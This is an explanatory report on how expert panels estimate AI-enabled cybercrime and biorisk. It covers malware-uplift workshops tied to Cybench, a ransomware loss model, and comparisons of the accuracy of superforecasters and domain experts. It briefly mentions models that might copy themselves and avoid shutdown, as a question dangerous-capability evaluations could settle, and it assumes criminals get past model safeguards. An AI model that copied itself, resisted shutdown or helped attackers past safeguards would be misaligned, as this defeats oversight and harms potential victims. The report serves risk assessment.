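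The organisers supplied the 25% baseline, which professional forecasters had produced in another study. They then chose five Cybench tasks relevant to malware, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 and 330 minutes. The tasks ranged from the analysis of a malicious script to a problem that involved getting past a web application's firewall.

The workshop was online and lasted two hours. The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes for each task: 7.5 minutes to read about it and write a first estimate, 5 to discuss it, and 2.5 to revise. Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted, but two couldn't attend and two left after the first hour. The remaining seven answered every question, but the organisers later excluded two for misreading what they were asked. That left five people for the three harder tasks, three in group A and two in group B.

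The averages below come from the experts' final estimates, which the study lists one by one. The first two rows include the two people who left early.

| Fastest human time for the hardest task solved | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

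In Murray and colleagues' summary of the results, models available at the time, which could reliably solve tasks of up to about half an hour, would raise the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%. A model that could solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%.

The second range is a misleading summary of what the experts thought. For the hardest task, the three experts in group A gave final estimates of 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in group B both gave 38%. Nobody's estimate was between 40% and 65%. The range is a compromise between the two groups, but a reader could easily think the experts roughly agreed on 50%.

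The combined average also depends on how many people happened to stay in each group. It is 58% with three people left in group A and two in group B, but it would be 55% if the groups had equal weight and about 51% if the group sizes were reversed.

Another oddity is that group A's average fell slightly between the 42-minute task and the two-hour one. A model that can solve the harder task can by assumption solve the easier one too, so it can't be less useful to a criminal. Yet two of the three experts who answered both questions lowered their estimates. One explained that the longer task seemed more tedious than creative, and that the skill it required would not carry over to more useful work. The experts were judging each task's relevance to malware as well as its difficulty. Human solving time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a task can take hours because it is dull or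 requires obscure knowledge.

### Why the two groups disagreed

Both groups had the same task descriptions and the same baseline. Their averages differed by about one percentage point for the easiest task and by 34 points for the hardest.

Group A reasoned that a model that solves hard technical problems would help the many criminal groups with limited technical skill. It also thought that the harder tasks were close to real malware development. One member had seen capable attackers go to great lengths to avoid the kind of firewall in the last task, and concluded that a model able to beat it would help a great deal.

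Group B saw each competition task as an isolated puzzle with a known solution, whereas writing malware that works inside a real company means handling many connected problems at once. Its members also doubted that many criminals could use a model well. One member wrote that they could not have solved the four-hour task in four hours, but that building tools around language models was still hard.

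The discussions probably widened the split. When estimating the last task, a member of group B wrote that the discussion had shifted the question from whether the task was hard to whether it resembled a real network. The organisers had put people from the same organisation into different groups, so employers don't explain the split. But with so few participants, nobody can tell whether the groups differed from the start or whether one argument in each group persuaded the others. A third group might have ended up anywhere between them.

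This disagreement is a clear case of the inference gap. The experts were told exactly what the model could do, so they disagreed only about how much those abilities would help a criminal. Group B's estimate rose by 11 points from the easiest task to the hardest. At the hardest task, group A's estimate was 34 points higher than group B's, so the choice of group changed the estimate about three times as much as task difficulty did within group B.

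Murray and colleagues conclude that building more hacking competitions for models won't help. A more accurate score on the same kind of puzzle would not answer group B's objection. They recommend using tests that more closely resemble the real activity, such as uplift studies, and combining tests that have different weaknesses. They also suggest studying the disagreement by finding out whether success in these competitions predicts success in real operations.

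The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives group B's position some support, since models that did very well on written virology questions didn't measurably help novices in the lab. But the analogy is limited because cybercrime is done at a computer, where a model that can run code may do part of the job itself, without having to explain it to an unskilled person. In biology, the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which was done entirely on computers, found a large benefit.

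Better instructions could close part of the gap. During the workshop, experts asked how well defended the company was, how skilled the criminals were with language models, and how long they had. Two people who assume different answers will give different probabilities even if they agree about AI. The pilot allowed 15 minutes per task, which left little time to uncover these differences.

### From one step to a whole attack

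*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) extended the method to nine complete scenarios, ranging from an amateur who redirects a company's invoice payments to a state agency that steals weapons designs. The researchers broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 things attackers try to achieve, such as gaining first entry or stealing data.

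Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. In this scenario, groups of about ten people with about $1 million in resources use ransomware supplied by a larger criminal operator to encrypt a victim's files, then demand money to unlock them. They also steal data and threaten to publish it. The victims have 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million.

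The researchers built the baseline from published figures, mostly for a period when few criminals used AI:

| Factor | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | | 6.4% | |
| Ransom paid per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.3 million | $0.65 million | $1.5 million |

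Multiplying the most likely values gives a loss of about $102 million a year. Most of it is the cost of getting businesses running again. The ransom figure is low because only 30% of victims are assumed to pay, at an average of $550,000.

Several of these inputs are products of several guesses. The researchers arrived at ten groups by starting with about 700 users of rented ransomware. They assumed that nearly a third of these were groups of the right size, that 40% of those groups attacked businesses of this size, that 40% of the remainder both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those broke in through the type of software weakness in the scenario. If two of these shares were off by a factor of two in the same direction, the estimated total loss would be off by a factor of four.

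The total is also a product of most likely values, which is lower than the average when the uncertainty stretches further upwards than downwards. For quantities, the researchers use a distribution whose average is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Treating the low and high figures in the table as absolute limits gives averages of 13.5 groups and about 229 attempts. With average costs calculated the same way, the expected loss is about $182 million. The true average would be higher because the low and high figures are 5th and 95th percentiles. The researchers therefore ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every factor from one expert's distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Each run uses only one expert's distributions so that it never combines one person's optimism about attackers with another's pessimism about damage.

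Two checks offer some reassurance about the baseline. The scenario implies that 100 people, out of perhaps 3,000 in the trade, collect about $21 million a year in ransoms. If everyone earned as much, the total would be around $600 million, which is not far from one firm's estimate of $813 million for ransom payments worldwide in 2024. Murray, Barrett and colleagues also secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for comment. He objected to all three, which suggests that he wasn't simply approving what he received. The test is weak evidence that reviewers would catch false estimates of AI's effect, because there are no past figures to check those against.

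### What the nine experts answered

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a two-round Delphi study. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of difficulty. For each of these 50 cases they gave the four figures that the IDEA protocol requires, or 200 numbers per round. They worked in their own time and met between the rounds in an online workshop run by superforecasters.

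The researchers conditioned five of the factors on Cybench and the other five on BountyBench, a benchmark of real software weaknesses that companies had paid people for reporting. BountyBench answers part of group B's objection, because its tasks come from software that people use. But the researchers admit that neither benchmark suits every factor. They linked ransom size to Cybench because Cybench includes cryptography tasks, though they note that ransom payments probably have little to do with either benchmark.

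The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more about quantities as the tasks got harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

One reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%. The five steps the experts estimated had baselines of 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining greater control, 65% for spreading through the network and 80% for the final encryption. If AI made all five certain, the chance of a successful attack would rise about ninefold, from 6.4% to a little under 60%, which is the most any expert's estimates could imply. The number of criminal groups has no such limit, so one expert can imagine 15 groups and another 500.

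The pilot supports this explanation. Its experts also estimated a probability, but from a baseline of 25%, which left plenty of room for higher estimates, and their answers spread out as the tasks got harder. Some of the agreement about probabilities in December may have come from the scale, so it isn't good evidence that experts understand the technical steps of an attack better than they understand criminals' behaviour.

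The workshop notes contain the reasons on each side:

| Factor | Why AI could raise it a lot | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | Newcomers could adapt old ransomware that is already public | Operators want deposits and a reputation, which AI can't supply |
| Attempts per group | AI could automate the slowest technical work | More attacks attract more attention, and groups may not want the risk |
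| Getting in | The harder tasks closely resemble real break-ins | The easier tasks would hardly help |
| Spreading through the network | AI could do hours of patient trial and error | Trial and error can set off alarms |
| Making the victim pay | AI could find more damaging data and write better threats | Company policy and professional negotiators decide the outcome |

The probability in the last row was among those experts disagreed about most. Many found it hard to draw any conclusion about extortion from a test of hacking. Earlier models tended to be good at everything or at nothing, so a model that programmed well also wrote well. Some experts thought that newer training methods had weakened this link, and that a model could now be excellent at technical work without being much better at persuasion. If they are right, a benchmark score is now less informative about abilities it doesn't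 test.

Dividing the attack into factors shows where the inference from benchmark scores to real attacks is uncertain, though it doesn't remove the uncertainty. In the pilot, two groups disagreed about whether puzzles resemble real work. In December, the breakdown showed that the experts mostly accepted the harder tasks as relevant to breaking in but doubted their relevance to extortion. Someone who wanted to reduce the uncertainty could then fund research on how criminals recruit and negotiate, rather than another test of hacking skill.

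The researchers also examined whether experts were less sure of themselves when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they correlated the width of the range around each estimate with the estimate's distance from the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Experts at the low end were about as confident when far from the average as when close to it. This could be overconfidence, although an expert who knew something the others didn't would show the same pattern.

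In the simulation based on the human answers, the average loss with AI help was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated losses. A minority of very high answers determined this average, as with the arithmetic mean of a biorisk panel.

### Results across the nine scenarios

For the other eight scenarios, the estimates of AI's effect came from language models prompted to answer as experts. Comparing the scenarios therefore gives little evidence of what human specialists believe.

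In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline, and a model that could solve every benchmark task raised it considerably further. The October 2025 AI caused the largest increase in invoice fraud by amateurs. The increases showed no clear pattern by type of attacker, so the results don't support the view that AI mainly helps beginners or that it mainly helps professionals. None of the four factors was the largest contributor in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest in any.

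In two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected loss fell when attackers had 2025 AI. The estimators explained that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall came from the arithmetic. Suppose the baseline estimate for the number of attacker groups is 10, with a range of 1 to 40 and an average of 13.5. An estimator who thinks AI makes no difference might repeat the 10 but give a narrower range of 8 to 12. The average is then 10, so the expected loss falls by about a quarter, although nobody has claimed that there will be fewer groups.

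Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, calling the results illustrative and a starting point for criticism. They think comparisons between scenarios and the direction of the effects can already help defenders set priorities. That is too generous for the smaller differences, since a habit of giving narrow ranges was enough to turn an increase into a decrease. It is more reasonable for large ones, such as the rise from the AI of 2025 to a model that solves everything.

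The estimates also leave out two things that would lower them. Like the pilot, the December study assumes every attacker has unrestricted use of the model. If only half of the groups in the pilot could get past the safeguards, the average chance of success with the most capable model would be 0.5 × 58% + 0.5 × 25%, or about 42%. The researchers left out safeguards because they thought determined criminals could get access to most abilities anyway. They also assumed defenders would not improve in response, because they thought attackers were likely to adopt AI sooner.

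A tenfold rise in ransomware losses would stand out in the yearly figures, but a smaller change might not. One security firm's surveys put the average ransom payment at $2 million in 2024 and $1 million in 2025. When figures vary this much from year to year, a doubling caused by AI could go unnoticed for years, or an ordinary rise in losses could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

### Where real models fit on the scale

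The experts imagined a model that solves every task up to a certain difficulty and fails on nearly everything harder. Real models' successes are more scattered. The best BountyBench result the researchers had came from OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, which found five of the weaknesses. Those five were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in the researchers' own ranking of 47 tasks by difficulty.

To match this record with the experts' answers, the researchers added the five ranks, which gives 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would take the total past 113, so they treated o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. The human experts had not considered the 14th task, so the researchers used the nearest easier task that the experts had considered. Their appendix ranks that task 13th in one place and 16th in another. If it was 16th, they should have used the third-ranked task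 under their own rule, and the experts' estimate for existing AI would probably have been lower.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 Cybench tasks that its developer, Anthropic, ran. It solved 99% of the tasks that took the fastest humans less than 21 minutes, half of those that took 21 to 90 minutes, and 14% of the rest. The researchers placed it at about the 20th of 42 tasks, which had taken humans 45 minutes. But the nearest easier task that the human experts had considered had taken 11 minutes, so their estimates for "state of the art" AI describe a model noticeably weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because only five tasks cover the whole benchmark, a model can improve a good deal before it reaches the next one and the estimate changes.

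Those scores are from October 2025 and no longer describe the best models. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in February 2025, and Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% that autumn. At the pace of 2025, a model would have solved every task by around August 2026, though the remaining tasks are the hardest and progress could have slowed. For Cybench, the study's estimates for a model that solves every task are therefore probably a better guide to today's best models than its "state of the art" estimates. Models had much further to go on BountyBench, where the best score was 12.5%.

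The curve gives the same probability for a model that solves every Cybench task and for any stronger successor. Murray, Barrett and colleagues chose benchmarks partly because they expected them to stay useful for longer than uplift trials, and they required that the best models score well below the maximum. Cybench met that requirement when they chose it. Once models solve all its tasks, the organisers will need harder tasks and a new panel to estimate what solving them implies about attack success.

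## Are domain experts or superforecasters more accurate?

In the ransomware study, the human estimates came from nine cybersecurity experts, and superforecasters only ran the workshop. The biorisk panels included both groups, which gave similar answers about an epidemic in 2028. But on larger and more distant catastrophes, the two groups have differed by a factor of 80 or more, so anyone who wants a single figure has to choose which group to rely on.

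### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They forecast outcomes related to nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI, over periods ranging from a few years to the end of the century. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions within separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Finally, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group and asked for new forecasts. The paper treats the tournament's biological forecasts as the "gold standard" for its own calculations.

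Williams, writing with the institute about the biological questions, reports that the median superforecaster estimated a 0.012% chance that pathogens, engineered or natural, will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The median biorisk expert estimated 1.01%, 84 times as high. Engineered pathogens accounted for much of the experts' extra concern. The expert figure is fragile because it is the median of only seven answers, though fourteen biorisk experts had started the tournament.

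AI specialists likewise estimated a much higher probability of AI causing human extinction this century than superforecasters did. Both groups considered pathogens less dangerous than AI or nuclear war.

Discussion hardly changed either side's views on AI. The organisers kept the pathogen questions out of the team discussions because they feared that written arguments about engineered diseases could be dangerous. They asked those questions only in surveys before and after the tournament.

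The two groups gave fairly similar estimates for the specific routes to disaster that the teams discussed, such as laboratory escapes and the use of bioweapons. An expert who agrees with superforecasters about these routes can give a far higher total without contradicting herself only if she sees danger elsewhere. Williams suggests that some experts may have been thinking of an AI that releases a pathogen by itself. The other explanation is that people in one or both groups never checked their total against their estimates for the individual routes.

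### Two months of argument about AI

In 2023 the institute tried to find out why the two sides had persuaded each other so little. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), it recruited 22 people with strongly opposed views. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. All eleven "concerned" participants were domain experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. Because the organisers picked people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups is wider than the gap between ordinary experts and superforecasters.

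Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. That drop had little to do with the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

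The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that a model had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

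The small number is partly a result of arithmetic, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that evaluations can't settle the argument. Suppose both people think there is a 20% chance that METR makes such a finding. The concerned participant would move to 45% after a finding and to 20% without one, so her estimate today is 25%. The sceptic would move to 3% or 0.5%, so his is 1%. The gap between them would be 42 points after a finding and 19.5 points without one. Weighted by the probabilities, that averages 24 points, the same as the gap now. A question can bring two people closer on average only if they disagree about how likely each result is, or if one result would make the less worried person the more worried one.

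The 5% fits what the institute had already noticed in the tournament, where experts and superforecasters often agreed about AI's near future but disagreed about extinction. A dangerous finding could still change the sceptics' views a lot, since they generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would sway them.

The two sides were closer about the long run. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at most cognitive work by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of severe harm over the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant 40%, using a wider set of outcomes that included a halving of the population. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Tests of models cannot show whether it is better to start from the observation that the world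 usually changes slowly, as the sceptics did, or from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived, as the concerned participants did.

### What the scored questions show

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily explain. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

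Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly, and the rules do well on both. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That is more than five times the gap between the groups, so an organiser would have gained far more from combining many answers than from choosing which group to ask.

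The questions about AI are an exception to this near-equality. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
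| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Multiplying down the columns gives this set of outcomes a probability about 65 times as high under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence for the experts if the four results were independent, but all four depend on how fast language models improved. Treated as a single piece of evidence, they favour the experts by a factor of between two and four.

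The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate only on AI. Some of their success on AI may therefore come from a general tendency to expect one's own field to advance, rather than from knowing how the technology works.

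Another test suggests that machine-learning researchers learned faster from their mistakes than superforecasters did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, tracked both groups' forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Both groups' forecasts for the MATH benchmark were far too low. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, while the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

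Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in one survey was about right for two demanding benchmarks, fairly close for two others, and 20 percentage points too low for Cybench. Some respondents had argued that Cybench was hard instead of extending its trend. The cyber panels take their conditions from Cybench, so anyone who asks such a panel when a model will reach a given score should first show the panel the trend.

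The newest evidence comes from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers one of its surveys, which closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

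The miss is less dramatic than it sounds because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and 14% would have been about two. According to a note under the institute's post, the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, but together they had solved three different ones. Still, GPT-5.2 exceeded the experts' forecast for five years ahead within weeks.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of task that a model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, so about four-fifths of the rise both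 groups expected by the end of the year had happened within three weeks.

Superforecasters no longer always expect slower progress than experts. Their median date for AI completing an eight-hour task was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had also raised their rating of AI's likely impact on society by about twice as much as experts had, though their rating was still slightly lower. If the two groups now have similar expectations of AI, the superforecasters' large errors from 2022 are a poor guide to the accuracy of their future forecasts.

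Misuse estimates also depend on how much models help people in practice. Every group in the laboratory trial overestimated this, though superforecasters came closest to the real success rates. The biorisk experts, however, had underestimated how quickly models would improve, expecting a model to match the best virologists on the VCT years later than one did. A panel that underestimates models' progress but overestimates how much they help beginners may still estimate the risk reasonably well, because the two errors partly cancel out. Correcting only one error could make the estimate worse.

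### Why either group might be better placed

Domain experts know which obstacles stop people. The cybersecurity expert who spotted Murray, Barrett and colleagues' falsified probabilities used knowledge that would take a generalist a long time to acquire. A generalist can read that a laboratory technique is difficult, but may not know whether it takes a beginner a week or a year to learn.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) mentions a long-term study in which experts predicted political events less well than crude statistical extrapolation. The paper suggests experts may do better on technology, because progress in fields such as computer hardware and genomics has been remarkably regular. Estimating misuse risk requires technical predictions, such as how soon a model will be able to give good laboratory advice, as well as predictions about attackers' intentions and police work,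 which are much more like the political questions on which experts did badly.

Superforecasters have a proven record on events up to about a year away. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Superforecasters also usually start from how often something has happened before. In the 2022 tournament, teams commonly estimated that pathogens killing more than 1% of the world's population within five years had historically occurred at a rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance of one by 2100. Most forecasters then lowered this estimate, citing improvements in medicine and public health.

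Forecasters' habit of starting from past cases helps much less with bioterrorism. Most forecasters counted only past attacks that would have met the question's definition, and for most of the bioweapons questions there were none. A forecaster must then decide how far above zero to go to account for failed attempts and for technology that makes an attack easier, and she has no track record of doing this well. She may still be more careful with small probabilities than an expert who rarely works with them.

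People who worry about catastrophe are more likely to join a panel on it. The tournament's organisers recruited partly through a forum for effective altruists and through organisations that work on existential risk. The institute told a reader who asked about this that its biorisk experts were probably more concerned than attendees of a global health security conference. Eight of the fourteen experts were graduate students, so they weren't a sample of the field's senior figures either. But people may have become worried because they studied the subject, and discounting their estimates would then ignore what they learned.

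Selection may bias the superforecasters too. They earned the title on short-run questions, where predicting little change often works, as the success of the no-change rule suggests. People who did well that way may be slow to expect an unprecedented disaster.

Superforecasters don't always give lower risk estimates than experts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports LEAP's May and June 2026 estimates of the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median expert 62%.

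### From short-run scores to rare catastrophes

Nobody will ever be able to usefully score the tournament's extinction estimates. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about their accuracy, just as a year without an epidemic would be for the biorisk panels' estimates.

The institute therefore checked whether the participants who did best on the 38 resolved questions shared a view of the long-term risks, and found that short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of various risks by 2100. This could mean that skill at short-run questions has no bearing on forecasting catastrophes. It could equally mean that 38 questions are too few to identify the skilled forecasters, which would hide a real connection. Even a strong correlation would indicate whose long-term estimates are more accurate only if people who forecast well a year ahead also forecast well decades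 ahead.

The next test of which group is more accurate comes in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts nine to one, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one. One such question can therefore badly damage the reputation of the group with the lower estimate, but it takes many to damage the other group's.

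The same problem makes it slow to check whether anyone is well calibrated at very small probabilities. Suppose one group gives 1% to each of a set of unrelated events and another group gives 0.1%. Even if none of the events happened, it would take about 300 of them to make 1% implausible by the usual 5% standard. There are too few catastrophes to ask about, so organisers would need to use lesser events that are individually rare but happen somewhere every year, such as particular kinds of industrial accident. A good record on those would at least show that a forecaster can tell 1% from 0.1%.

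Organisers could also score forecasts of the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Williams proposes questions about how many DNA companies screen their orders voluntarily, how many people graduate in virology, and how well AI comes to understand biology. Forecasts of cybercrime losses could be scored every year. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and LEAP's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Such results would bear on an estimate of catastrophe only if the panellists had written down beforehand how each step affects their estimate.

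Question wording will also limit these tests. The median expert and the median superforecaster in LEAP both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count because the models had already been released.

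Some decisions don't require knowing which group is more accurate. One sceptic in the AI project, whose own estimate was far below the concerned group's, wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy response, because both are much too high.

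## Which biases distort the estimates, and what reduces them?

Experts and superforecasters on the same panel answer the same questions, in the same order, from the same background material. If any of these biases the estimates, it affects both groups, so choosing the more accurate group won't correct the error. Organisers can detect the bias only by varying the procedure and checking whether the answers change.

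### The order of the questions

In the malware pilot, Murray and colleagues presented five hacking tasks from easiest to hardest. Some participants said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise their probability with each new task. Someone who has just answered 30% and then sees a harder task knows the number should go up, and the easiest response is to add something to 30.

Part of this pull is legitimate, since estimates shouldn't fall as the tasks get harder, and the rising order helps people stay consistent. The bias is in how much people raise their estimates from one task to the next. Group B's average rose by 11 points over the five tasks, so the order can't explain most of group A's 44-point rise if it raised everyone's estimates by about the same number of points. But the pull may have been stronger in group A, whose members were already raising their estimates more with each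 task.

The pilot can't settle this because everyone saw the tasks in the same order. An organiser could have one group work up from the easiest task and another work down from the hardest, then compare their answers. If the answers differed, their average would be right only if the two groups erred by equal amounts in opposite directions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes a survey with a similar problem. The survey asked some questions as "by what year is this 50% likely?" and others as "how likely is this within 25 years?". The two forms are logically equivalent but drew different answers on every prediction question, so the researchers averaged them, which is right only under the same condition.

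### A starting figure from the organisers

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to start from it and adjust too little, which is called anchoring. In the pilot, the experts saw a figure of 25% for the chance that the criminals create their malware without a language model. On the first task, six of the seven experts whose answers appear in the study gave a first estimate between 25% and 35%. Later, one expert answered 25.1%. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish 25% from 25.1%, so the expert was adding a token amount to the organisers' figure to indicate that the model would hardly help.

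Starting from the 25% baseline isn't a fault in itself, because the organisers wanted experts to adjust from it. But the baseline was also an estimate, and any error in it carries into every later answer. An expert who would have said 10% or 50% had no way to show it. Organisers could test how much the baseline affects the answers by giving half the panel a baseline of 10% and the other half 40%. If the two groups' final answers stayed 30 points apart, the experts would have estimated only what AI adds, and the rest of each answer would have come from the organisers' baseline.

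A panellist's own earlier answer can also be an anchor. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks in a three-round Delphi study. To save effort, the second- and third-round questionnaires came with each expert's earlier answers filled in. Experts who left an answer unchanged may therefore have still agreed with it, or may have been too tired to reconsider it.

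Asking participants for a private baseline first, as the biorisk panels did, keeps them from anchoring on a figure from the organisers, but they can still anchor on published figures, such as the 2025 panel's 0.3%.

### Misread questions

One expert in the pilot's group B first estimated 75% for the easiest task, then revised this to 30% after a five-minute discussion. The space for a reason is blank, but the expert may have first answered the opposite question, since 75% is the chance that the criminals fail without a model.

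| Group B, easiest task | First estimates | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 25%, 25.5%, 75% | 25.5%, 25.5%, 30% |
| Average | 42% | 27% |
| Median | 25.5% | 25.5% |

This error came to light in discussion because the number stood out. A misreading that produces a plausible number is harder to notice. Murray and colleagues learned only from conversations after the workshop that the two experts they later excluded had misunderstood the question.

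Written reasons should expose more of these mistakes if organisers require them. Organisers could also begin with a practice question whose answer is obvious to anyone who understands the format. The pilot provides a little evidence that discussion helps, since one answer was corrected, but none for written reasons or practice questions.

Organisers can also misinterpret the answers. In one survey of its LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. It reported the answers as the chance of each scenario. A reader objected in a comment on *Introducing LEAP* that the answers may not be probabilities, since someone could think it 51% likely that 30% of the panel will choose "slow". The same reader had earlier pointed out that the figures described which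 scenario would fit best, not which would come true, and the institute agreed to correct that wording.

### Agreement within a group

In the pilot, discussion narrowed the spread of estimates within each group but widened the gap between the group averages from 18 points to 25 on the task that took the fastest humans about four hours. The three members of group A began at 40%, 55% and 60% and finished at 55%, 60% and 60%. The two members of group B began at 32% and 35%, and both finished at 33%.

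On the two middle tasks, however, discussion narrowed the gap slightly, from 16 points to 14 and from 10 to 9. Most of the disagreement on those tasks was therefore already present in the first estimates, which members made before discussing each task. Even those estimates weren't fully independent, because members had already heard each other's general views on earlier tasks.

When members of a group converge, for whatever reason, the organisers have fewer independent opinions than panellists. If five panellists work in two groups and everyone in a group finishes with nearly the same estimate, they provide about two independent opinions, and a confidence interval that treats them as five will be too narrow.

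Splitting a panel into separate groups makes convergence visible but doesn't prevent it. This worked in the pilot, though the test was small. A single group of five might have reported close agreement on 70% or on 38%, depending on who spoke first. Anonymous written exchange, as in the Delphi method, removes the pressure from confident speakers, though panellists can still see where the majority stands.

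### Ranges that are too narrow

Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, which helps explain why Colson and Cooke found so few experts statistically accurate. People may build a range outwards from their best guess and stop at the first value that seems implausible.

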